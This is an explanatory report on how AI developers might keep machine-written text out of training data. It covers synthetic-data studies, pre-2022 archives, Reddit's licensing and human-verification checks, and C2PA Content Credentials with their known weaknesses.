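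Developers also add machine-made text to their corpora on purpose. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to three billion parameters, to find out when this helps. They tested two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers, and textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords or outlines.

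| Training text | Result compared with ordinary web text |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Reached the same error with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably worse |
| One third textbook chapters, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbook chapters, one third web text | Worse |

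The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. High shares of synthetic text hurt larger models more, and using a more powerful model to write the text didn't necessarily help.

Rewriting may work so well partly because it also cleaned up the unfiltered web text used in this study. The facts and opinions still came from the original pages. A rewritten page would fail any test of human authorship, yet a developer would be right to include it in the training data. The textbook chapters drew on much less human text, and they were the ones that did harm in large amounts.

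These results cover one round of training, so they don't show what would happen if the resulting models wrote the next corpus. Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed. They also chose and controlled their synthetic text, whereas a web crawler picks up whatever people have published, including spam.

### Archives from before ChatGPT

A developer can get a large supply of almost entirely human text, without asking anyone to prove its origin, by using web pages crawled before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that these crawls would become valuable and give early developers an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the leading laboratories have already collected this data. Newcomers can also use Common Crawl, whose public archive goes back to 2008.

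An archive's collection date is a kind of attestation. The archive vouches that it held a page on a certain day, and an early enough date makes it unlikely that a modern chatbot wrote the page. One such statement can cover billions of pages, and no writer has to show a passport or have an iris scanned. The date has to be when the archive collected the page, because anyone can put "2019" at the top of a page written yesterday. The archive also has to show that nobody has altered the files since, an integrity claim that digital signatures support well.

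Some text from before 2022 is also machine-generated, since spam programs, machine translation and earlier language models already existed. A text's age also doesn't prove that its writer was honest or had only one account. These problems seem minor for pretraining.

The greater problem is that an archive from 2022 contains nothing about later elections, laws, scientific discoveries or software. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's argument, training on it again can't supply new information either. A developer can use the archive as a permanent base but still needs newer text.

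### How much of a corpus needs proof

These results give little reason to demand proof of human origin for every document. While most new text is still human, perfect labels would bring only a limited benefit, and imperfect filters can provide part of it. Suppose that 76% of a crawl is human, and a detector wrongly discards 5% of the human text while letting through 20% of the machine-made text (the error rates are made up). The human share of what remains is

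$$\frac{0.76\times0.95}{0.76\times0.95+0.24\times0.20} \approx 0.94$$

The developer keeps 77% of the crawl, and nobody has had to identify themselves.

Detectors will get worse as models write more like people. This is less of a problem for the average properties of text, because text that even the best possible detector can't distinguish from human text must be statistically close to it. But a model could leave out all the subjects that make up the rarest 0.1% of human writing, and its text would still be almost impossible for that detector to distinguish from human text.

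Filters can also remove rare material. If the 5% of human text that the detector discards comes mostly from non-native speakers, the filter causes the loss it was supposed to prevent. Requiring a credential for every document would probably be worse. It would exclude dead authors, anonymous writers and people without identity documents, and it would favour whichever countries and websites adopted the system first.

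Proof of human authorship is easier to justify for a protected share of the corpus than for all of it, particularly for recent text in small languages or on rare subjects, where a few machine-written sites could outnumber the human ones. The case would be much stronger if machines wrote more than half of all new text. Even then, a developer might get most of what it needs from publishers, broadcasters and other sources it has reason to trust, without checking each writer.

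The case for requiring proof of human authorship is strongest for test data. The experiments that revealed model collapse compared each generation of models with held-out original data. If chatbots had written the test data too, a model that had lost the same rare cases as those chatbots could still score well. A test set can also be small enough to check carefully. About 9,600 randomly chosen documents are enough to estimate a percentage to within one point at 95% confidence, although measuring performance on rare subjects would require more documents about them.

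## Reddit and the accounts behind text sold for AI training

Developers can buy recent human text from websites whose users wrote it. Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities called *subreddits*, is one of the best-known sellers. Reddit told investors in 2024 that its users had written more than one billion posts and 16 billion comments, and called this material "a foundational part" of the training of many leading language models.

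Reddit's executives present the text as human. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, quotes chief executive Steve Huffman's claim in October that the site "captures the human experience" as no other platform can. But Reddit checks whether a human runs an account only in some cases, and its rules allow the accounts it checks to post text written by a chatbot.

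### What the licences are worth

Reddit disclosed data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years in the filing for its 2024 stock market listing, according to 404 Media. Reuters reported at the time that Google would pay $60 million a year to train its models on Reddit's content. OpenAI also has a licence, and The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) describes the two companies' deals as worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million still to earn from contracts lasting more than a year, mainly for content licensing.

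Licensing is a small part of Reddit's business. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $847 million of its $895 million in revenue. The remaining $48 million, which includes licensing, was 35% higher than a year earlier. Investors had hoped for more licensing, and Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July after it announced no new licences. A week earlier, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was considering whether to renew its Google deal, because AI answers in Google's search results were reducing its traffic.

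Reddit users wrote an average of 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments a day in 2023, or about 3.2 billion items that year. Google's $60 million works out to about two cents per new item, and much less if the archive is counted too. Checking authorship at five cents per item would therefore cost more than twice what Google pays for the text.

Marketers may value a Reddit comment more highly than AI developers do. Chatbots cite Reddit very often, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so a planted recommendation can reach people who never visit the site. In November 2026, the small news site Novaknown found sellers advertising upvotes at two cents each and comments from established accounts at 20 cents (*Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human*, 2026). These prices suggest that some buyers will pay ten times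 as much for a fake comment as Google pays for an average one, though the advertisements don't show how many of these comments get past Reddit's filters.

### The policy of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", Huffman wrote that Reddit would label permitted automated accounts, continue to remove harmful ones, and ask some accounts to show that a person was behind them (summarised in PPC Land, 2026).

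The labels appeared on account profiles from 31 March. "Developer Platform App" marks programs built with Reddit's own developer tools, and "App" marks other automated accounts that Reddit has identified or their owners have registered. The labels attest that an account is not human, which is much easier than attesting that one is, because no person has to prove anything. An AI developer that received the labels with the text could leave those accounts out of its training data. A missing label is weak evidence that an account is human, since the operator of a deceptive bot won't register it.

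Reddit also reported removing about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). That figure doesn't include similar accounts that remain. New accounts were on sale for about nine cents each in November, so replacing all 100,000 would cost their operators a total of roughly $9,300 a day.

Reddit's human checks apply only to accounts that look automated. One sign, Slashdot reported, is how quickly an account tries to write or post. An account that fails may face restrictions. Huffman called the checks "rare" and said they would not apply to most users, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

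Reddit has 130 million daily users, so checking 1% of them would involve 1.3 million users. Help Net Security doesn't report how many accounts Reddit had checked or expected to check. Without that number and the results of the checks, outsiders can't tell how many suspicious accounts belonged to real people, or infer anything about the accounts Reddit never checked.

### What each check would show

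Reddit began with passkeys and Face ID. A *passkey* is a private key that a phone or password manager creates for one account. When the user logs in, the device uses the key to sign a new random message from the website, usually after the user unlocks the device with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. The device checks the face or fingerprint itself, so the website never receives either.

A passkey is therefore an easy and private way to show that a person is present, provided that the device really did ask someone to unlock it. It doesn't show that each account belongs to a different person, because one person can create 50 passkeys for 50 accounts and unlock them all with the same thumb. Huffman acknowledges this limit in his post, describing a passkey as proof only that "a human probably did something".

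The post also names outside biometric services, such as World ID, and services that check government identity documents.

| Check | Presence | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, including Face ID | Suggests that someone unlocked a device | No | Shows that the same key is back, though perhaps not the same person |
| Outside biometrics, such as World ID | Yes, if the service tests for a live person | Yes, if the service compares everyone who enrols and Reddit refuses repeats | Only if Reddit repeats the check |
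| Government ID | Only if the service compares the document with a live face | Only if somebody looks for the same document behind other accounts | Only if Reddit repeats the check |

None of these checks supports authorship or integrity.

Even World ID's iris scan would do little to stop one person from running many accounts if Reddit required it only for suspicious ones. Suppose one person runs 50 accounts and Reddit flags two of them. The person can verify the first with a World ID. If Reddit checks for repeats, the same World ID won't work for the second, but the other 48 are unaffected. Reddit could enforce a limit of one account per person only if it checked every account. It doesn't appear to want such a limit, since it encourages people who run automated accounts to keep a separate one for personal use.

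World ID would also bring a conflict of interest. Its co-founder, Sam Altman, runs OpenAI, one of Reddit's licensees, and held 8.7% of Reddit in February 2024, according to Robison (2024). Organisations connected to Altman would be both buying the text and vouching for the people who posted it.

Government ID is the option Reddit likes least, but age-verification laws may require it in the United Kingdom, Australia and some US states. Its main purpose there is to show that a user is an adult, which matters little to buyers of training data.

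### Anonymity and the company's reply

Many people use Reddit because they don't have to give their names. When Huffman mentioned identity checks in an interview a few days before the announcement, the remark "caused a stir", according to *Reddit officially addresses bot problems, ID verification stance* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* warned that requiring personal data for verification could be a dealbreaker for users who value their anonymity.

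Reddit replied that it wants to know whether a user is human, not who the user is. Huffman promised that no system Reddit used would expose a person's identity to Reddit, or their username and activity to the company doing the check. Reddit also said it was prioritizing methods that don't require anyone to store identity data for long.

Having an outside company check passports is a good way to keep Reddit itself from learning people's names. It protects less well against leaks, because the company has to handle the passports, however briefly, and users must trust it to delete them. Passkeys provide the least information of these checks, but they are also the safest because no such company is involved.

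The burden also falls on people whom Reddit wrongly suspects. Someone who pastes in several long replies drafted elsewhere might look automated and then have to pass a check or risk losing use of the account.

### A verified account can post a chatbot's text

Reddit's sitewide rules allow people to write posts and comments with AI, although individual subreddits may forbid it. Huffman defended the policy by calling AI writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He said Reddit's priority for now is to make sure a live human is behind each account.

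That is a reasonable policy for a discussion site. Someone writing in a second language may want help with grammar, and Reddit can't reliably distinguish a post with corrected grammar from one written entirely by a machine. But the policy means a developer can't assume that a human wrote the text posted from a verified account.

Before the policy, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments over about four months on r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim. Users awarded them 137 "deltas", the subreddit's mark for a comment that changed someone's mind, and more than 10,000 upvotes, according to IBTimes UK's *Face ID on Reddit*. The subreddit's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, after collecting the data.

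Novaknown argues that these accounts would have passed Reddit's new check because a researcher was behind each of them. That seems right for a passkey, which any of the researchers could have unlocked. If every account had needed its own World ID, the team would have needed a different person for each, but the comments would have been just as artificial.

A developer training on that subreddit would have collected false personal stories with unusually good signs of quality, such as upvotes and deltas. Those measure how readers reacted, so they can't show that a story is true.

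### Filtering spam with language models

In July 2026, Reddit described how it uses language models against spam. Older filters often missed subtle, coordinated promotion, and the company said newer models were better at finding it. 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam* (2026) reports that Reddit's systems also look for bots from the moment someone creates an account. By Reddit's figures, its systems block 23 million views of spam a day, catch about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancel nearly two million fake votes.

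Reddit also said that users' exposure to spam was 20% lower in January to March 2026 than in the previous quarter, according to InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026). The human checks can't explain much of that fall, because Reddit announced them six days before the quarter ended. The figures come from Reddit, and counting the spam that filters catch doesn't measure how much they miss.

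The 25,000 items amount to about 0.3% of what users posted on an average day in 2023. Reddit's filter is meant to catch spam and manipulation, so a sincere comment that someone wrote with ChatGPT would pass.

### Estimates of the machine-written share

Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities and helps moderate one on Reddit, cites an estimate that about 16% of the internet is AI-generated (*Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, 2026). The estimate comes from GPTZero, which sells an AI detector. Gilbert puts the share at up to 40% on LinkedIn and only around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia.

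| Text | Machine-written share | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlable web pages | About 24% | August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues' sample, corrected for detectors' errors |
| The internet | About 16% | Cited in September 2026 | GPTZero, a seller of detectors |
| LinkedIn | Up to 40% | Cited in September 2026 | Gilbert gives no method |
| Reddit | About 5% | Cited in September 2026 | Gilbert gives no method |
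| Wikipedia | About 5% | October 2024 | Research covered in Wikipedia's newsletter, which Gilbert links to |

The two figures for the web needn't conflict. Visokay and colleagues counted pages that contained any AI-generated or AI-edited text, so a long page with one such passage could count. The lower estimate comes from a seller of detectors, even though it has an interest in people worrying about AI text.

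The figures for individual sites are much weaker evidence, because a detector's mistakes matter most when the true share is low. To illustrate with made-up error rates, suppose a detector flags 5% of Reddit comments. After correcting for errors, the true share is 2.3% if the detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 3% of human text, but 8.2% if it catches half of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. Many Reddit comments are also very short, which makes them hard to classify.

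If about 5% of new posts and comments on Reddit are machine-written, and the site still gets as many as it did in 2023, that is more than 400,000 a day. The spam filters catch about 25,000 a day. Much of the difference may be AI writing that Reddit's rules permit.

A 5% share of planted text would do little harm to a large pretraining corpus, judging by the model-collapse results. But the share could vary widely by subject. A subreddit about medieval history might have almost no planted text while threads recommending mattresses are full of it, and a developer that used those threads to learn what people think of mattresses would be badly misled.

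### Volunteers who judge what is human

Gilbert credits volunteer moderators for much of Reddit's and Wikipedia's low share of AI-generated text. This is plausible, but comparing a few websites can't establish it, because the sites also differ in other ways. People write on LinkedIn partly to impress employers, for example, which may give them more reason to use a chatbot.

On AskHistorians, the subreddit Gilbert helps to run, volunteer moderators remove every answer that isn't detailed and well founded, including jokes and bare links. They do this because Reddit's voting system favours early answers, and good answers take time to write. Chatbots have made this problem worse by producing long, confident answers in seconds. The moderators used to assess only whether a writer knew the subject, but now they also have to assess whether the writer used AI.

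Gilbert acknowledges that AskHistorians moderators have banned real people as bots and wrongly accused others of using AI, and that some of those people left the community. The subreddit permits some uses of AI and lets people appeal. Users also accuse each other, and once accused a famous historian who had contributed for years. The people accused are often still learning English or have disabilities, so human judgment has a bias similar to that of automated detectors.

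Unlike Reddit's account checks, moderators examine the text itself. But when a moderator reads an answer and leaves it up, no signed statement records that judgement, so a developer can't tell the answer from one that nobody examined. The developer can still prefer text from strictly moderated subreddits, but it would be relying on unpaid people who have made no promise to it and could stop moderating at any time without Reddit breaking a licence.

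Language models are now taking over part of their work. In August 2026, Reddit announced the Rules Hub, an optional tool that judges whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rules (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). More than 700 communities had tested it. Moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. In a subreddit that bans AI writing, automatic removal could depend on one language model's guess about whether another wrote the post. Flagging leaves that decision to a person but saves less of the volunteers' time, which Gilbert says is already short.

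## Content Credentials as signed records of how a file was made

Content Credentials, the standard from the industry group C2PA, attach to a file a signed record of how it was made, whereas Reddit's moderators leave no signed record of their judgements. Each credential describes one item rather than a person, which is closer to what a developer filtering a corpus needs.

So far, Content Credentials are better at marking the output of cooperative AI companies than at identifying human work, and they are weakest for text.

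### One photograph, from camera to crawler

Suppose a woman photographs a harbour with a phone that supports the standard. Under the technical specification from C2PA (2026), the phone does four things:

1. It writes *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the time.
2. It runs the image data through a hash function and puts the result in another assertion. If anyone later changes a pixel, the hash no longer matches.
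3. It lists all the assertions in a single document, the *claim*.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the holder of that key.

The phone then embeds the whole record in the image file. Anyone can create a certificate and sign a record that passes the mathematical checks, so C2PA keeps a *trust list* of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. A verifier marks a record as "trusted" only if its certificate traces back to an authority on a trust list.

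The woman now opens the picture in a photo editor and uses an AI tool to remove a tree. The editor checks the phone's record, notes the result and writes a second record. This one lists two actions: opening an existing file, identified by a hash of its record, and editing it with AI. The editor signs the new record, and the file carries both.

She puts the picture on her own website, where an AI developer's crawler downloads it. The crawler can check both signatures and confirm that the picture matches the editor's hash. It can't check the phone's hash, because the original pixels are gone. It has to rely on the editor's note that the original pixels matched it when she opened the file, so an editing program that falsifies this note could attach a genuine camera record to a picture the camera never took.

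If she posts the picture on a social network instead, the network will probably resize it and save a new copy without the records, so the crawler will find no record of how the picture was made.

### How a record declares AI or human origin

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) explains how software should record where content came from. The main signal is the *digital source type* field, whose values come from a vocabulary that the press standards body IPTC maintains.

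| Value | What the signer declares |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | An AI model made the whole file, without existing media as its main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model corrected, enhanced or added to the file |
| compositeSynthetic | The file combines several elements, and AI generated at least one |
| humanEdits | A human produced the content or made the edit |

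The vocabulary also has a value for media that a device captured, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

The photo editor would give the harbour picture the second value, which covers anything from removing a tree to replacing most of the scene. C2PA therefore recommends that software also record which part changed. In the white paper's example of a removed tree, the altered rectangle measures 415 by 390 pixels. That is about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel photograph, and a developer might reasonably treat the rest as an ordinary photograph. Software can also mark three paragraphs of a PDF or four seconds of a song. It may leave out the location if it can't tell exactly where the change was.

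The white paper assigns the "humanEdits" value to content that a human produced, but its worked example is an AI-generated image that a person then altered. A developer that collected every file with this value would therefore also collect retouched AI images. To exclude them, it would have to check the whole chain of records for AI at any earlier step.

A newer, optional assertion gives more detail about AI use, including the model's name and how closely a human supervised it. One level of supervision is "prompt-guided", which presumably means someone typed a request and the model generated the content without further human input.

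### Who declares it

The signer is usually software or a device. Early versions of the standard could identify people in the record, but version 2.0, released in January 2024, stopped using its term "actor" for humans and organisations. It also introduced the C2PA trust list, for certificates issued to hardware and software. A signed "humanEdits" value is therefore typically an editing program's statement that a person made the changes, and the signature proves only which program made that statement.

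The statement's reliability depends on what the program could observe. An image generator can record that it generated an image, and an editor can record when somebody uses its built-in AI tool, but both have little information about material from elsewhere. A word processor, like Humanly's typing log, can't detect where typed words came from, so even if it works correctly, it could sign "humanEdits" for a chatbot's answer that somebody retyped.

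Declarations of AI origin are more believable than declarations of human origin. The program that generates a file can directly record that it did so, and few people gain anything by passing off their own work as a machine's. A false declaration of human origin can be worth money, and the program making it may have no way to check whether it's true.

Similarly, a camera's record can show that a device captured a scene, but not whether a human made what is in the scene. For example, a photograph of a poster is genuine even if an AI designed the poster.

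### Support for plain text

Most of a language model's pretraining corpus is text, which the C2PA standard was slow to support. A plain text file has no obvious place for a hidden record, and in September 2025 C2PA still listed text among the formats whose records had to be kept in a separate file or online store.

Version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026, added a way to write the record into the text itself as invisible characters. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a free software library, lists three methods in version 2.4: invisible characters, a labelled block in a comment or header, and a tag in a web page's code. The library's makers expect the invisible characters to survive copying and pasting.

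The record still covers only the exact text. If an editor corrects one comma, or a forum user quotes one paragraph of an article, the hash won't match, even though a person wrote every word.

Developers' own data cleaning would also destroy many of these records. Developers usually extract the readable text from a web page and discard the surrounding code, and many also remove unusual characters. To use the records, a developer would have to read them before cleaning the page, then store the result with the cleaned text. This is feasible, but it means changing the first stage of a pipeline that processes billions of pages.

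### Lost records and older work

Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems strip these records from images, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of data-governance technology and law. According to the survey, a record is evidence of a file's origin, but its absence is not evidence either way. World Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, interviewed a member of one AI company's technical team for *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, its review of the standard. The interviewee called this routine stripping the main obstacle to systems sharing C2PA records.

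C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online store and use the picture itself to look it up. An invisible watermark in the image can carry an identifier for the record. If there is no watermark, software can compute a *fingerprint*, a summary of how the picture looks that stays roughly the same after resizing. Fingerprint matches are approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review the retrieved records. That is practical for a newspaper checking one photograph, but not for a crawler. Reviewing just 1% of a billion images for ten seconds each would take one person about 14 years of full-time work.

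Older work was never signed. The first version of the standard dates from December 2021, and the first consumer camera to support it, Leica's M11-P, came out in October 2023. People can now add a record and a trusted time-stamp to an old photograph, but the time-stamp shows only that the file existed on the day they added it. For older material, an archive's collection date is much better evidence of its age.

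Suppose a developer today checks the records on 1,000 crawled images, of which AI made 200 and humans made 800 (the numbers are made up). Sixty of the AI images still carry a record declaring that AI made them, and eight of the human-made ones carry a camera's record.

The developer could discard the images declared to be AI-made. That would leave 940, of which 140 are AI-made, so the AI share would fall from 20% to about 15%. This filter is easy to apply and worth using. The developer could instead keep only images with a camera's record, but that would leave eight very reliable photographs, mostly by people who had recently bought an expensive phone or camera. This would ruin the collection, although it could help to build a small test set.

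### How widely people use it

C2PA had more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates by July 2026, up from a little over 300 participants in September 2025. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the Content Authenticity Initiative, the standard's main promoter, highlights two products from 2025, a professional video camera from Sony and Google's Pixel 10 phone, which it says put the technology in the hands of millions. C2PA also started a conformance program that lists approved products.

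These figures count organisations and products. Neither group gives the share of new images that carry a record, or the share that still carry one when a crawler finds them. The second share matters most to a developer. A phone maker can sell millions of supporting phones without raising that share much if their owners mainly post on sites that strip the records.

### Withdrawn certificates and disagreeing tools

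A trusted device can sign something it shouldn't, as Nikon's Z6III camera did. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced an update for the camera that included an "Authenticity Service" to make images more credible. Eight days later, the company confirmed a flaw. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack got a Z6III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

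Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far. Signed pictures from honest photographers also stopped counting as proof.

Revoking a certificate helps only if verification tools check for revocation. PetaPixel found that the available tools contained code for this check but didn't run it by default. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues tested a signed AI image from the affected camera (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). One approved tool reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

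The same analysis, which its authors describe as the first comprehensive independent one, found several other failures:

- Somebody could replace the time-stamp on a record without verifiers noticing.
- The location attached to a Pixel 10 Pro photograph could change while the record still passed.
- A signed image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

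Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the standard isn't yet fit for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. They add that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't involve examining the source code.

C2PA argues that most of these problems lie in products, not in the standard. One of the standard's main drafters made this argument to the World Privacy Forum about earlier forgeries. It fairly describes the flaw in Nikon's camera, but it is less convincing for revocation, because the specification makes revocation checks optional. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers say version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

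An AI developer is in a better position than a newspaper reader. It can run its own verifier, check for revoked certificates and ignore signers with a bad history. It can also save the result on the day it collects a file, so it doesn't matter if the certificate later expires. One forged photograph among a billion does little damage to a pretraining corpus. A popular program that signed wrong source types by default would do much more, because millions of files would have the same error and all of them would pass verification.

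### Location, identity and the right to leave things out

Content Credentials can reveal information about the person who made a file. The World Privacy Forum lists coordinates, altitude, dates and device models among the data they can contain. A Nikon camera can also identify the photographer, according to Nikon's manual. People looking at a picture usually see a short summary, but any company that handles the file can read all the data that hasn't been removed. An expert who tested the standard while observing an election warned that the data could identify a particular phone and its owner, exposing people to persecution.

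C2PA replies that the system is opt-in. It asks software makers in its guidance to let creators control whether a record includes personal details, and in January 2024 it removed the naming of people from the core standard. The separate Creator Assertions Working Group started a month later and now maintains an optional extension for people who want their names attached, as many artists and news organisations do.

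People can also *redact* a record, which means removing some of its assertions when the file becomes part of a new one. They can remove the location, but not the list of edits or the hash, because a verifier needs both. The new record shows that an assertion was removed and usually what kind it was.

These protections are sensible, but C2PA can't make companies respect them. In its own assessment of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, C2PA acknowledges that software may add sensitive details automatically and that governments could use signing certificates to suppress speech. Opting in is also less voluntary if search engines, advertisers or AI developers treat unsigned work as suspect, because photographers who leave the feature off are then at a disadvantage.

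Privacy also explains two of the security failures. The standard makes revocation checks optional because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal who is looking at which file. The Pixel kept its location data outside the protected part of the file. This option exists so that people can delete such data later, but it also let somebody change the data. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that better designs could protect both privacy and integrity, for example with additional signatures.

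A developer that only wants to know whether AI made the images in its corpus can reduce the privacy risk by reading each image's source type and discarding the rest of the record. If it keeps the full records, its training archive will also contain a very large list of where people were and when. The records of AI images can be sensitive too, since they may include the user's prompt.

### Marking what machines make

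The opposite approach is to mark machine-made content. A handful of companies then do the marking, and nobody has to prove that they are human, as with Reddit's labels for automated accounts.

Some large developers already mark their images in two ways. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of realistic AI images, describes how OpenAI combines Content Credentials with SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and uses in its own image models. The watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the signed record is lost. The paper still advises users to test whether either signal survives ordinary cropping, re-encoding and messaging apps.

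Governments have begun to require such marks. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a few months' grace for systems already on the market. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require hidden labels in a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible ones. Online platforms must also check for the hidden labels.

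California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies only to providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2026 and added a rule that, from 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from what users upload, as far as this is technically feasible. This rule would deal with the most common way records disappear, and it may matter more to developers of AI models than the marking itself.

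In the earlier example, 60 of the 200 AI images still carried a declaration when the crawler found them. If laws and watermarks raised that number to 160, discarding those images would cut the AI share of the collection from 20% to about 5%, and the people who made the other 800 images would not have to do anything.

The remaining 5% would tend to be the worst material, because people who run freely available models on their own computers can often leave the marks out, and spammers have a strong reason to do so. Marks are also harder to preserve in text, where rewriting a sentence can remove them.

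Even so, a developer that watermarks its own output can recognise much of it when it turns up in a crawl. Theories of model collapse mostly concern this kind of text, so recognising it may be the most useful thing a watermark can do for training data.

### Labels for books and records for datasets

In January 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Writers promise that a human wrote the text, apart from minor AI help such as spelling checks, and the Guild licenses them to use its trademark. Nobody watches them write, so the mark depends on a named person facing legal and reputational risk if the promise is false.

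The label is weak as technology, but it attests to authorship, which is the claim a developer wants. It also takes little effort for what it covers, since one promise can cover 100,000 words. Its drawback is that it covers only writers who apply for it.

Another option is to document whole datasets. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who run the Data Provenance Initiative, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites often omitted or misreported the datasets' licences. In a 2024 position paper, they argued that developers need a common framework covering where data came from, whether its creators consented and whether it is authentic, because each existing tool handles only part of this.

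Content Credentials can support this approach. A signer can make one record for a collection of files, and C2PA suggests using such records to link a model's output to the dataset behind it. Suppose a company has 10,000 students write essays by hand in supervised halls, then scans and transcribes the essays. It could sign a single record for the collection, with a description of how it supervised the students. The signature would show that nobody had swapped an essay since the company signed the record. The evidence that humans wrote the essays would come from the supervision, which a buyer could ask to inspect.

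A dataset also goes straight from seller to buyer, so no social network strips its record. For recent speech, expert answers or test questions, one signed account of how the data was collected seems more useful than separate signatures from 10,000 devices.

### Whether developers use credentials to choose training data

No major AI developer is publicly known to select or reject training data by its Content Credentials. But developers disclose little about how they filter data, so one could easily be discarding images declared as AI-made without announcing it.

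Most existing links between the standard and training data concern permission. The Creator Assertions Working Group maintains an assertion that lets people allow, forbid or restrict four uses of their work: data mining, input to a trained model, training generative models and training other models. The core standard had its own version of this assertion until 2024. The World Privacy Forum describes a research prototype that reads creators' choices from Content Credentials and pays those who let developers train on their images.

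A developer that honoured these choices would know whether it may train on a picture but would still need the source type to learn whether AI made it, because owners can permit or forbid training on both AI-generated and human-made images.
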